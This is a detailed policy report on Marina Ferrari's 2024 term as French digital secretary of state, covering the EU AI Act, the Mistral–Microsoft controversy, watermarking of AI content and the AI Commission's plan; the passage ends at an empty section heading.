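# Marina Ferrari and French AI policy, February to September 2024

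## Who Marina Ferrari is and what her office could decide

Marina Ferrari is a French centrist politician who served as Secretary of State for Digital Affairs from 8 February to 21 September 2024, under Prime Minister Gabriel Attal. Secretary of state is the lowest rank in a French government. Her brief included artificial intelligence, fibre-optic cables, online scams and much else. She has been Minister of Sports since October 2025.

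Her seven months in the digital post matter for AI policy mostly because of their timing. The European Union was completing the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence. An expert committee delivered a national AI plan to President Emmanuel Macron five weeks after her appointment. France was also preparing to host the February 2025 Paris summit, the third in a new series of international summits on AI.

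That series began on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government brought together ministers, AI companies and researchers to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Twenty-eight countries, including France, the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories accepted that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not, and singled out risks in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop proportionate policies, while leaving each country free to choose its own rules. The declaration was not binding, and it included no limits on development and no means of inspection. South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings. Ferrari was still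 a member of parliament at the time, and Jean-Noël Barrot held the digital post.

### From Aix-les-Bains to the Economy Ministry

Ferrari comes from Aix-les-Bains, a spa town in the Alpine department of Savoie, and held only local elected offices before 2022. She joined the town council in March 2008 and served as deputy mayor for economic affairs, according to the speaker's biography in Paris Blockchain Week's *Marina Ferrari*. Her time as deputy mayor ended in December 2018 according to that biography, but Ferrari gave December 2019 in the declaration of interests she signed on 24 February 2024 for HATVP, the French authority for transparency in public life. From April 2015 to June 2021 she was also a vice-president of the Savoie department, in charge of higher education and energy. Since November 2020 she has led the Savoie branch of MoDem, François Bayrou's centrist party, which is allied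 with Macron.

Ferrari has degrees in political science, international relations and defence. From 2017 to June 2022 she was head of administration and human resources at Lunabee Studio, a mobile app maker in Chambéry. That month she was elected to the National Assembly for Savoie's first constituency, and she became a secretary of the Assembly's Finance Committee.

Macron appointed Ferrari on 8 February 2024, when he and Attal filled the junior posts in the government. Barrot, who had held the digital portfolio, moved to European affairs the same day (Présidence de la République, 2024). The portfolio dropped one rank, from minister delegate to secretary of state.

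She took over on 12 February. The Société informatique de France, the country's learned society for computer science, quoted her speech in its open letter, *Lettre ouverte à Marina Ferrari, secrétaire d’État au numérique*. She said France had to succeed in "deep tech" (companies built on scientific research) and "green tech" for the sake of its sovereignty, its appeal to investors and its response to the climate and energy problem. She described her task as both securing the long-term success of French digital companies and helping everyone in France cope with new technology in daily life. She later reminded deputies that she had stressed the second part, digital inclusion, in the speech. AI does not appear by name in the quoted passages.

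### What a secretary of state can sign, negotiate and answer for

In the Présidence de la République's *Décret du 8 février 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2024), Macron attached Ferrari to Bruno Le Maire, the Minister of the Economy, Finance and Industrial and Digital Sovereignty, and gave her a seat in the Council of Ministers only for matters within her remit. Three ministers delegate also worked under Le Maire, and Ferrari was the ministry's only secretary of state.

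A secretary of state like Ferrari exercises powers delegated by a senior minister. Appointment decrees usually say this in the words Macron used for another secretary of state, Dominique Faure, in the Présidence de la République's *Décret no 2022-1083 du 29 juillet 2022* (2022), which made her responsible for rural affairs "par délégation", that is, on behalf of her minister. Junior ministers generally sign orders in the senior minister's name and countersign decrees in their field jointly with the minister. They rely on the ministry's civil servants but do not head the ministry. This constrained Ferrari on AI, because the official who coordinated the national AI strategy worked in the Economy Ministry's enterprise directorate, as the organisation chart in the Direction générale des Entreprises' *Rapport d’activité 2024* shows.

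The clearest example of what the office could achieve within its own remit is unrelated to AI. Ferrari concluded a deal with Orange, the former state telephone monopoly, and then defended it in parliament. Orange had fallen behind on its commitments to lay fibre and had already incurred a penalty in 2023. Ferrari told deputies in March 2024 that the state could either punish the company again, and lose time in a legal dispute, or negotiate better terms. Barrot had opened the negotiation, and Ferrari signed the agreement in Dunkirk on 12 March. Orange agreed to connect 1.12 million homes and business premises, and to clear the backlog in the 55 worst-served groups of municipalities, close to 140,000 premises, by the end of the year. It also took on half of the work needed to raise coverage in the densest urban areas from 92 to 96 percent, and agreed to keep a reduced tariff for poorer households.

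On 21 February 2024, thirteen days after Ferrari's appointment, the government cancelled 10 billion euros of that year's spending. The Ministère de l’Économie's *Décret no 2024-124 du 21 février 2024 portant annulation de crédits* (2024) rests on a report by Le Maire and the minister delegate for public accounts, Thomas Cazenave. The cuts affected the national broadband programme. Although Le Maire and Cazenave, both senior to Ferrari, had made them, the deputy Marie-Agnès Poussier-Winsback asked Ferrari to account for them in a written question to the Assemblée nationale, *Annulations de crédits qui pourraient impacter le déploiement de la fibre*.

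The Constitution gives the larger decisions to the Prime Minister and the President. The Prime Minister directs the government's work, introduces its bills and settles disputes between ministers. A secretary of state can speak for France on European law when the EU's digital ministers meet, but a secretariat under the Prime Minister sets the French position beforehand, and French diplomats in Brussels do most of the negotiating. The President negotiates and ratifies treaties and by custom leads for France at summits. Macron chose his own envoy for the Paris AI summit, Anne Bouverot, and the Foreign Ministry had its own ambassador for digital affairs.

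Ministries over which Ferrari had no authority also handled parts of AI policy. Sylvie Retailleau was responsible for research, and Rachida Dati, the Minister of Culture, for copyright. Stanislas Guerini, the minister for the civil service, oversaw the state's own computing through DINUM, the directorate that supports open-source software and digital skills across the administration.

French deputies had complained about this arrangement for years. In October 2024, Philippe Latombe, a member of Ferrari's own parliamentary group, recalled the criticism in a written question at the Assemblée nationale, *Périmètre du portefeuille du secrétariat d'État chargé de l'IA et du numérique*. He wrote that many experts had objected to putting digital affairs under the Economy Ministry, because the subject reaches well beyond economics, and had called for a full ministry. Yet Latombe thought the next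 arrangement was worse, because Ferrari's successor started out under the Ministry of Higher Education, which narrowed the post's reach even further. By the time the government replied in March 2025, it had moved the post back to the Economy Ministry, which it defended as the place where digital and economic policy could fit together. Both points have some force, since the Economy Ministry gave Ferrari access to the officials who dealt with companies and industrial subsidies but also put her under one of the most powerful ministers in the government.

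### AI's share of the portfolio

Ferrari's first parliamentary hearing, on 13 March 2024, gives a fair idea of how thinly her office's work was spread. The official subject before the National Assembly's culture and education committee was the future of news and information. In an hour and a quarter, she also dealt with fibre, pornography sites, text-message fraud, health data, cloud storage, press revenues and the number of French-speaking moderators at TikTok (687, she said, against 52 at X) (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2024).

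In her opening statement she named two priorities, fighting the manipulation of information and recruiting more women into digital jobs. She mentioned AI mainly as a source of false content. The deputies were more interested in AI, and about six of the fourteen who questioned her asked mainly about it or its effect on authors and the press. The date probably raised that number, since the European Parliament had adopted the AI Act that day and the AI Commission, the expert committee on national AI policy, had submitted its report that morning.

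Ferrari had programmes to run on digital inclusion. She told the deputies that the state had trained a little over 18,000 of a planned 20,000 helpers to assist people who struggle with online services, and that high turnover made continuous training necessary. Almost 4,000 other advisers were teaching people to manage by themselves. She closed by inviting the deputies to treat her as their "hub" for digital questions, which was accurate because her office connected people with decision-makers more often than it made decisions itself.

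The main law of her term was SREN, an online safety bill that Barrot had brought through its first readings in 2023. Ferrari took over for the last stage. The bill included a filter against fraudulent websites, age checks for pornography, and a penalty that lets courts ban convicted harassers from social networks. The two chambers reached a compromise on 26 March 2024 and parliament passed the text on 10 April, according to economie.gouv.fr's *Loi numérique* (2024). Macron signed it into law on 21 May.

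On 22 March, Ferrari closed a meeting of technology executives in Strasbourg by announcing three measures to strengthen French and European cloud services, according to Numeum's *Rencontres Numériques de Strasbourg* (2024). Three days later she presented France's plan for meeting the EU's 2030 digital targets. The Direction générale des Entreprises, the enterprise directorate, wrote the plan, and its *Présentation de la feuille de route de la France* (2024) lists the four headings as skills, infrastructure, business and public services. On 7 May she answered deputies in a debate on national digital security, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *1re séance du 7 mai 2024* (2024). In the Assemblée nationale's *Décret d'application de la loi « cybersécurité »*, the Socialist leader Olivier Faure asked her why a cybersecurity law of March 2022 was still not in force almost two years later.

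### The dissolution and the caretaker months

There was a working parliament for only the first four months of this work. Macron dissolved the National Assembly on 9 June 2024, after his side lost the European elections badly. The legislative elections on 30 June and 7 July left no group with a majority. Macron accepted Attal's resignation on 16 July but did not appoint a new Prime Minister until 5 September or a new government until 21 September. Ferrari held her post for 226 days, including 122 before the dissolution and a final 67 as a member of a government that had resigned.

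Such a government stays on to handle what French law calls *affaires courantes*, or current business. The Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, has applied this rule since a 1952 ruling. Outgoing ministers may take the routine decisions that keep the administration running and act in an emergency, but they may not make new political choices that would bind the next government. A judge can annul a decree that exceeds these limits. Ferrari could therefore keep signing routine documents and representing her ministry, but she could hardly launch an AI programme or commit new money to one. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August, in the middle of this period.

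Ferrari had meanwhile won her seat back. In a declaration to the HATVP signed in October 2025, she listed herself as a deputy from July to September 2024 and as secretary of state until September, so the two positions overlapped. The Constitution normally forbids holding both. The outgoing government held that the ban no longer applied to ministers who had resigned, and seventeen of them voted when the Assembly chose its president on 18 July, despite protests from the left.

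### After the digital post

The new Prime Minister, Michel Barnier, kept Ferrari in government and promoted her. The Présidence de la République's *Décret du 21 septembre 2024 relatif à la composition du Gouvernement* (2024) made her minister delegate for the tourism economy, still within the Economy Ministry. She held the post for three months. The Assembly voted out Barnier's government in December, and Nathalie Delattre received the tourism post in the government list of 23 December, which the Journal officiel (2024) printed the next day. Ferrari returned to the Assembly in January 2025, after the one-month wait that French law requires between leaving a ministry and retaking a parliamentary seat.

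Sébastien Lecornu made Ferrari Minister of Sports, Youth and Community Life on 5 October 2025. His government resigned the next day, but he gave her the same post in his second government a week later, and she still holds it. In September 2026 she was in Lyon defending the 2030 Winter Olympics (Guiraud, 2026, *JO 2030*). On 20 November she told journalists that genetic sex tests for female athletes were a form of extreme violence against women (Silva, 2026, *Ministra da França é contra testes genéticos em atletas do sexo feminino*).

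Clara Chappaz succeeded Ferrari in the digital post. According to her declaration to the HATVP, Chappaz had run the French Tech mission, the government's agency for start-ups, since November 2021. Her new title listed artificial intelligence before digital affairs. She began as a secretary of state under the Minister of Higher Education and Research. In December 2024 she moved to the Economy Ministry as a minister delegate, the rank Barrot had held, and she was in office when the Paris summit met on 10 and 11 February 2025. Naïma Moutchou held the portfolio for a week in October 2025, during Lecornu's short-lived first government. Anne Le Hénanff then took over as minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, and she was still in the post when senators questioned her about the government's AI strategy on 4 November 2026. *Souveraineté et emplois* (Molierac, 2026) covered that hearing.

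## Her position on the European AI Act, Mistral AI and AI-generated content

European negotiators had settled the content of the AI Act two months before Ferrari took office. She had to defend the Act and France's position in the negotiations before parliament, which she did mainly in two exchanges with deputies in March 2024. Both were about Mistral AI, a Paris start-up founded in 2023 that develops large language models.

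### What the Act requires

The Act sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It permits high-risk uses, such as screening job applications or assessing loans, but requires the developers to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with a machine. The Act adds no duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

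A general-purpose model does not fit this scheme, because the same model can write poems or screen job applicants. Lawmakers therefore added separate duties for the developers of such models. They must document how they built and tested their models and give technical information to firms that build products on them. They must also respect copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining and publish a summary of their training data, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *AI Act greenlighted by the Council of the EU* explains. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supplies the template for the summary.

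The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also classify a model below it as having systemic risk.

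The AI Act exempts developers who publish a model's parameters under a free licence from supplying the technical documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still meet the copyright requirements. Closed models of any size are not exempt, which is why it mattered politically whether Mistral was an open-source company.

### Adoption before and after her appointment

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. The European Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on 9 December 2023 (European Commission, 2024), and the 27 member states approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024. Ferrari was appointed on 8 February. On the day of her appointment, the Journal officiel published the National Assembly's first exchange about the vote, *IA Act* (Assemblée nationale), in which the Minister of Culture, Rachida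 Dati, answered for the government.

The Act still needed two votes. The European Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to *AI Act adopted by EU co-legislators*, a notice from FERA, the European federation of screen directors. The Council, where national ministers sit, gave final approval on 21 May, the day the Seoul AI summit opened. Open Future's *Council approves the AI Act* records that the Council's vote was unanimous. The Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2024) shows that it took place at a meeting of transport, telecommunications and energy ministers. It is unclear whether Ferrari attended.

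### What France had wanted

France objected mainly to the rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that developers of these models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, while the law regulated uses of AI. Macron was still objecting two days after the December deal, warning that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

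Mistral and the French government had both lobbied for looser rules, "ostensibly to avoid over-regulating smaller startups", according to Coulter (2024) in the Reuters report *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal, official says*.

Cédric O made the argument at greater length in May 2026, under oath before a parliamentary inquiry. He had held Ferrari's post until May 2022, co-founded Mistral in April 2023 and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), he objected that the Act regulates a technology by its power, regardless of whether people use it to study clouds or make products for children. He said the law does not regulate hammers but forbids hitting people with them. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

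O overstated one part of the burden when he said that developers above the compute threshold must seek an authorisation, whereas the Act requires them to notify the Commission. He conceded that the rules were no problem for a company with as much money as Mistral but said that they hurt small start-ups. Yet in 2024 a training run above the threshold cost tens of millions of euros, which few small start-ups could afford. His argument is stronger against the basic duties, which apply below the threshold, and it may become stronger as training gets cheaper. There is also a case for regulating the models themselves, since a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it, and the firms that build those products cannot easily inspect how it was trained.

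France repeated several of its concerns in a formal statement for the final vote, which appears in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It welcomed the Act as the first building block of AI regulation worldwide and asked for it to be applied in a way that favoured innovation. It wanted the training-data summary to balance trade secrets against the rights of authors, and the EU to update the criteria for classifying general-purpose models as technology advanced. The statement names no minister. By then France had stopped contesting the model rules but was still trying to influence how the Commission would apply them.

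Police use of facial recognition was another French interest. In a parliamentary question in early 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Directive européenne sur l'intelligence artificielle*), the left-wing deputy Ugo Bernalicis cited an investigation by the news outlet Disclose, which reported that France had manoeuvred secretly in 2023 to allow real-time biometric recognition in public places. The Act bans such recognition for policing, with exceptions that Austria called too broad in its statement for the May vote. The French statement did not mention the subject.

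### The Mistral dispute

On Monday 26 February 2024, Ferrari's third week in office, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership. Euractiv's *French MPs voice sovereignty, competition concerns after Microsoft-Mistral AI deal* reported an outcry in the European Parliament and worries among French deputies about competition and sovereignty in cloud computing. Microsoft invested 15 million euros in Mistral, which would convert into shares at the next funding round, and agreed to offer Mistral's models on Azure, its cloud platform. Mistral also released its strongest model that day, as a closed model.

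Some members of the European Parliament felt cheated. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, who had worked on the Act, told Reuters that the talk of European champions seemed to have been a front for American big tech. "European regulators have been played," she said. A French finance ministry official replied that the government had learned of the deal only when the companies announced it, and called the deal great news. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, described the deal as a reselling agreement and said the company remained independent, Coulter reported.

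Ferrari first answered for the government in early March, when Mireille Clapot, a deputy from Macron's party, asked what she thought of Mistral's "renunciation" of open source. In the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* (2024), Ferrari replied that Mistral had had a hybrid model from the beginning, partly open source and partly commercial. She thought France should be delighted that such a young company could strike a deal with Microsoft. She also argued that Mistral's plan to sell through many channels would reduce the risk of economic concentration.

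That last argument holds for AI models but not for cloud services. The deal increased competition between models by giving Azure customers an alternative to those of OpenAI, Microsoft's main partner. But it also made Azure more attractive in the cloud market, where French deputies feared American dominance. A Mistral representative told Paris city officials that the company aimed to sell through every cloud provider, according to a hearing record from Ville de Paris (2025). That would limit Mistral's dependence on Microsoft but do little for European cloud companies.

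At the committee hearing of 13 March, Maxime Minot, a deputy from the conservative Republicans, said that France had done all it could to weaken the political balance of the Act in December, and had then tried to assemble a blocking minority before the member states' vote in February. Citing the press, he said it had done this to protect Mistral, on the advice of one of Ferrari's predecessors and in the name of open source and European champions. Meanwhile, he said, Mistral had spent weeks negotiating to sell a closed model with Microsoft. Minot called the company's stance deceitful and objected that public money, notably from the state investment bank Bpifrance, had helped pay for its lobbying. He asked Ferrari exactly what public funding Mistral had received.

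Ferrari rejected his wording and said she had already spoken very clearly about Mistral in the press. She said France had favoured an open approach in the negotiations so that European AI could benefit from a community of developers and open data. She would not advocate for any one company, but she said Mistral had announced its hybrid model when it was founded and the Microsoft deal concerned the commercial half. When a French company ranks among the world's three best, she said, people should be pleased rather than attack it. France would continue to defend openness in Europe, according to the Assemblée nationale record.

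Her claim about the hybrid model has good support. In December 2023, more than two months before the Microsoft deal, Mistral had begun selling access to a model whose parameters it did not publish, so close observers could see that it would not give everything away. The economist Rémi Bourgeot took the other view in *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*, describing a champion of open source that had campaigned to relax the Act and then made a "proprietary U-turn". The disagreement is partly about emphasis. Mistral had not hidden its commercial plans, but its openness had been a large part of the political case for sparing it.

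Ferrari's reply did not answer Minot's main point. If France wanted to protect open models, it could have asked only for the exemption they received. The November paper would have spared closed models from binding rules as well. Ferrari did not explain why defending openness required this, and she did not address the alleged blocking minority. If France did try to form one, it failed, since the vote of 2 February was unanimous. The finance ministry's denial did not settle the matter either, because a government could be unaware of the Microsoft deal and still know that Mistral meant to sell closed models. However, all of this had happened under Barrot, and Ferrari was defending decisions she had not made.

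Ferrari did not answer the question about money. Bpifrance had taken part in Mistral's first funding round in June 2023, so the state had a financial interest in the company whose regulation it was negotiating. She gave no figure and did not explain that the state receives shares in return for such an investment, which makes it different from a subsidy for lobbying.

The state later began using Mistral's closed models as well. A November 2025 agreement from DINUM (2025), the state's digital directorate, allows tests of these models in government software until June 2026, on servers certified under SecNumCloud, the French security standard for cloud services. Microsoft and Mistral have since expanded their partnership to include computing infrastructure in Europe, according to Technology Magazine's *Microsoft and Mistral to Boost European Sovereign AI*.

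### Marking what machines make

At the hearing, Ferrari told the deputies that the Act would give France more ways to combat AI-generated content, because developers would have to make such content identifiable. Géraldine Bannier, a deputy from Ferrari's own group, asked how that could work in practice, since anyone can copy the text of a watermarked article into a new document without the watermark.

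Ferrari agreed that there was a problem. She described a watermark as a kind of digital tattoo that identifies synthetic content, and said that visible marks are not always robust. People can break them, or duplicate the content without the mark. For instance, someone can crop a logo out of the corner of a picture. She also pointed to cryptographic marking, which ties the mark to the pixels of an image or to the acoustic fingerprint of a recording. This leaves no separate label to cut off, and software can look for the mark in the content itself.

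She said the difficulty was that these newer techniques were proprietary. If each company keeps its method to itself, a newspaper or social network needs a separate detector for every company's output, and a missing mark proves little. Ferrari concluded that work was urgently needed on a common standard, which the Act encourages at European level. The Act does ask developers to mark their output in a machine-readable form and to make their methods work together as far as is technically feasible.

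It was her most technical answer on AI at the hearing, and a sound one for images and audio, but it did not solve Bannier's problem, which was about text. Text has no pixels to mark, and although developers can hide a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, rewriting the passage weakens or removes it. A standard also does little about people who run an open model on their own computers and switch the marking off, which was awkward for a government that was promoting open models. Emmanuelle Anthoine had asked whether AI companies should pay the press for training data, and Ferrari left the terms of any payment to later European work.

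### Disinformation and the risks she did not name

Ferrari was interested in marking AI-generated content mainly because of disinformation. She told the committee that generative AI was making false news spread virally, and she called propaganda and foreign interference an insidious threat to French democracy. Her evidence came from Viginum, the service France set up in 2021 to detect foreign manipulation online. It had found nearly sixty threats around the 2022 elections and classed five of them as foreign digital interference. She expected the 2024 European election campaign to bring more. The figures show that foreign interference was real, but they predate the release of ChatGPT, so they are little help in judging what generative AI had added to it.

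Most of the remedies she offered were general rules for online platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges the largest ones to assess and reduce the risks they pose to public debate, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The SREN bill would let Arcom, the French media regulator, quickly stop the distribution of outlets under EU sanctions, which she presented as a response to Russian propaganda. She also wanted schools to teach pupils how to judge what they see online. When the Socialist Stéphane Delautrette asked for special attention to climate disinformation, she twice declined, saying that the state should deal with false information as a whole.

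At the same hearing she acknowledged that AI uses a great deal of energy, that patients worry about their health data, and that models trained mostly on American data pose a cultural problem for Europe. She did not mention loss of human control over AI, or its use to develop biological or other weapons. The subject of the hearing explains much of this omission, but of the three dangers that France and the other Bletchley signatories had singled out four months earlier, she connected only disinformation with AI.

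The Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du mardi 07 mai 2024* (2024) records an exchange on 7 May between Clapot and Ferrari about cybersecurity, another of the Bletchley dangers. Clapot said that AI was making attacks easier and asked how France could keep up with American and Chinese competitors. Ferrari described the national cybersecurity strategy, its billion-euro budget and its research programmes, but did not address the point about AI.

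The Economy Ministry addressed a wider set of dangers in writing, though not in Ferrari's name. In *Les dangers de l'intelligence artificielle*, the deputy Emmanuelle Ménard had asked in May 2023 about job losses and a Snapchat chatbot that gave disturbing sexual advice to minors. The ministry replied on 16 April 2024 that the government had supported the February compromise on the Act, and that the text protected citizens, including minors, against abusive and high-risk uses. The ministry still expected the AI Commission's report "in early March", so officials had evidently drafted the reply weeks earlier and not updated it.

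Ferrari's speeches after the Council's final vote do not mention the Act. About a week after the vote, the deputy Paul Midy asked her what the government planned next on AI, and her reply, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle*, dealt only with training and education. On 5 June she addressed a business conference on AI adoption. According to Artefact's *Key learnings from the introduction words of Marina Ferrari* (2024), she praised Mistral again, said that people would come to trust AI through concrete benefits in their daily lives, and mentioned the need to protect against misuse in half a sentence.

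Two deputies sought further answers from her in writing. Ledoux (2024), in *Intelligence artificielle*, asked about AI regulation, and the Economy Ministry passed the question to her on 16 April. Lorho (2024), in *Modalités de contrôle relatives à l'IA Act*, asked about independent oversight in a question published on 11 June, but confused the EU's Council with the Council of Europe, a separate organisation. Both questions lapsed that day because of the dissolution.

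### The Act and France in late 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Those for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, a change covered in Euronews' *Les nouvelles règles de l'UE sur l'IA entrent en vigueur* (2026). Transparency rules for AI-generated content, the subject of Ferrari's exchange with Bannier, began to apply the same day, according to JSS's *AI Act* (2026).

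The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply that day too. The Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), a day after France and Germany jointly called for a delay. The official reason was that companies needed technical standards and guidelines that did not yet exist. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the old deadline (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026)). High-risk systems sold on their own now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products until 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The regulation also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian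 regulator.

Although O objected to the rules on models, he told the inquiry that he regretted the delay. His new company sells AI educational products to parents, and he thought strict rules should apply to tools for children, even at a cost to his own business.

Macron has since taken a harder line on children's use of AI. Loupia's *Chatbots, jouets connectés* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he told the newspaper Les Échos that the state must ban any uses of AI that put children at risk. This fits France's old preference for regulating uses. An expert commission that reported to him on 10 November went further, recommending that companies complete a multidisciplinary risk assessment before they put any generative AI system on the market for the general public (Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026)). The Act requires no such assessment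 for an ordinary chatbot. Because the Act sets common rules for selling AI systems across the EU, France would probably have to persuade the other member states before it could impose one.

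## Her part in the French AI programme after the AI Commission's report

Ferrari neither commissioned nor wrote the plan that shaped French AI policy in 2024. Élisabeth Borne, then Prime Minister, announced the AI Commission in September 2023, according to *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from the French research-data centre CASD. Borne wanted practical proposals for putting France at the forefront of AI. The commission's co-chairs were Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion.

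The other thirteen members included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist; Arthur Mensch of Mistral; Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had held the digital post before Barrot; a trade unionist; and a specialist in copyright law. All served in a personal capacity. They strongly supported open models, which suited both Meta and Mistral. Their main reasons were more competition and easier inspection by outsiders, and the validity of those reasons does not depend on who gave them.

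The Commission delivered the report to Macron on the morning of 13 March 2024, a few hours before Ferrari's first parliamentary hearing. Aghion and Bouverot presented it to parliament's science office on 26 March, in a session recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 188* (2024). The report names lead ministries for each of its 25 recommendations. The Economy Ministry is listed for about ten of them, and Ferrari's office is listed for none.

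### What the Commission proposed

The English edition, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), puts the cost at 27 billion euros over five years, or about 0.3 percent of public spending. These are the main items:

| Area | Main proposal | Cost over five years (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A European industry for specialised chips | 7,700 |
| Public services | Better digital infrastructure and AI tools | 5,500 |
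| Companies | A 10-billion-euro "France & AI" fund | 3,600 |
| Health care | Easier circulation of data | 3,000 |
| Training | AI in all higher education, plus courses for workers and artists | 1,420 |
| Public research | An "AI exception" to administrative rules, and better pay | 1,025 |
| Computing power | More data centres in France | 1,000 |
| World governance | A World AI Organization | 300 |
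| Cultural data | A platform linking archives and AI developers | 35 |
| Testing | Public and private evaluators of AI systems | 15 |

Large companies would put 7 billion euros into the investment fund and the state 3 billion. Part of the money would go to other investment funds, part directly into companies, and part into loans for digital projects.

The AI Commission wanted France to secure 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, from private suppliers in 2024. That was about 3 percent of Nvidia's forecast output for the year, in line with France's share of the world economy. A tax credit would help companies rent computing power, but only from data centres in France, because the aim was to attract data centres rather than subsidise computing in general.

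The "AI exception" was meant to keep researchers in the public sector. The Commission's members estimated that paperwork took up at least a third of a public researcher's time, while companies commonly paid ten times as much as the public sector. They wanted administrators to commit to deadlines for answering researchers' requests, and they thought salaries above 80,000 euros a year should be possible without special arrangements.

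The World AI Organization would set binding standards for AI systems and assess the state of the science, as the IPCC does for climate change. Governments and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats. Researchers, companies, public-interest groups and local territories would share the rest. Including them would bring in expertise that governments lack, but it would also give companies a vote on the rules they must follow.

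### How the report treats severe risks

The AI Commission answered the question "Should we be afraid of AI?" with a qualified no. Its members wrote that existing AI would not end humanity, and that an existential threat was hypothetical and should not dominate policy. They still thought it called for vigilance, and wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to spot new dangers early.

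The AI Commission's report gave little space to specific dangers. A chart lists biosecurity, cyberterrorism and "critical emergent behavior", but the text has only one sentence on biological and chemical weapons, in which the members wrote that generative AI did not seem to make them easier to produce than an online search would. They relied on an exercise published in January 2024 by RAND, an American research organisation, which could show only what the models of the time contributed. They saw no reason to expect AI to give cybercriminals a lasting advantage, provided that defenders adopted it too.

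They also confused two well-known warnings. They described the May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but cited the March 2023 open letter, whose signatories asked developers to pause training the most powerful models for six months.

A later chapter accepts that machines will overtake people in more and more fields. The Commission's members expected this to happen gradually. Much of their calm depended on that assumption, since gradual change leaves time to adapt, but they offered little evidence for it. The bad outcomes they described were manipulated information, workers left behind and technology concentrated in a few hands. They did not discuss how people would keep control of systems more capable than themselves.

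The budget reflects the same priorities, as testing would receive 15 million euros, about one euro in every 1,800. The members also opposed making a single "AI Safety Office" solely responsible for applying the AI Act in France, because they wanted each sector's regulator to build up its own expertise. That makes sense for a medical scanner that uses AI, but less so for a general-purpose model, which doesn't belong to any one sector.

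### Training and the announcements of 21 May

Macron set out the government's response on 21 May 2024, just before VivaTech, the Paris technology fair. He called AI an "existential battle" on which Europe's ability to create wealth would depend, according to Euronews' *Macron announces new investments in tech* (2024). He promised 400 million euros for nine university centres and wanted to raise the number of people trained in AI each year from 40,000 to 100,000. He also announced an investment fund, with a quarter of the money coming from the state, but did not give its total size.

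The university money came from a programme that the French government had announced in June 2023, three months before it created the AI Commission, and would fund over five years, as Research Professional News' *French AI clusters up and running with €360m to play with* (2024) reported. The programme was part of a strategy that the French government (2023) had presented the same month, worth nearly 2.2 billion euros over five years, including 1.5 billion of public money. The government's press document and AEF info's *Clusters IA* (2024) both put the grants at 360 million euros. Four of the nine winners were existing AI institutes, in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur.

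About a week after Macron's speech, Paul Midy, a deputy from the President's party, summarised the announcements in the National Assembly and asked Ferrari what came next. The conservative Aurélien Pradié called out that Ferrari had written Midy's question for him. According to the Assemblée nationale record, she began her answer with lower secondary school, where the government had already revised the technology and media-literacy courses. Pupils in the final year, aged 14 or 15, would learn about AI through Pix, the state's online test of digital skills. The nine centres would use their 400 million euros to create new chairs and attract researchers. For people already in work, she cited courses that professional bodies were developing and a 200-million-euro call for projects on "skills and jobs of the future".

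Most of this was other people's work. Ferrari credited the university money to Macron and thanked Nicole Belloubet, the Education Minister, for the measures in schools. The call for projects already existed, and the AI Commission had discussed it in its report. Ferrari put forward an idea as her own wish only at the end, when she said she wanted the state and local authorities to consider how to provide AI training for France's digital advisers, who help people learn to use online services. It was a sensible use of a network she already oversaw, but she set no funding or date for it, and Macron dissolved the Assembly less than two weeks later.

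Her answer also left out two weaknesses the AI Commission had found, which a skills test does little to fix. School lessons on AI did not form a progressive course for every pupil, and the state's university programmes did not reach many students because they did not cover the whole country and specialised teachers were scarce.

She was more directly involved in promoting AI to small firms. According to the digital roadmap she presented on 25 March, France lagged slightly in getting such firms to use digital tools. The Direction générale des Entreprises promised in the roadmap to help these firms adopt AI, manage data and use cloud services.

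### French data and who should be paid for it

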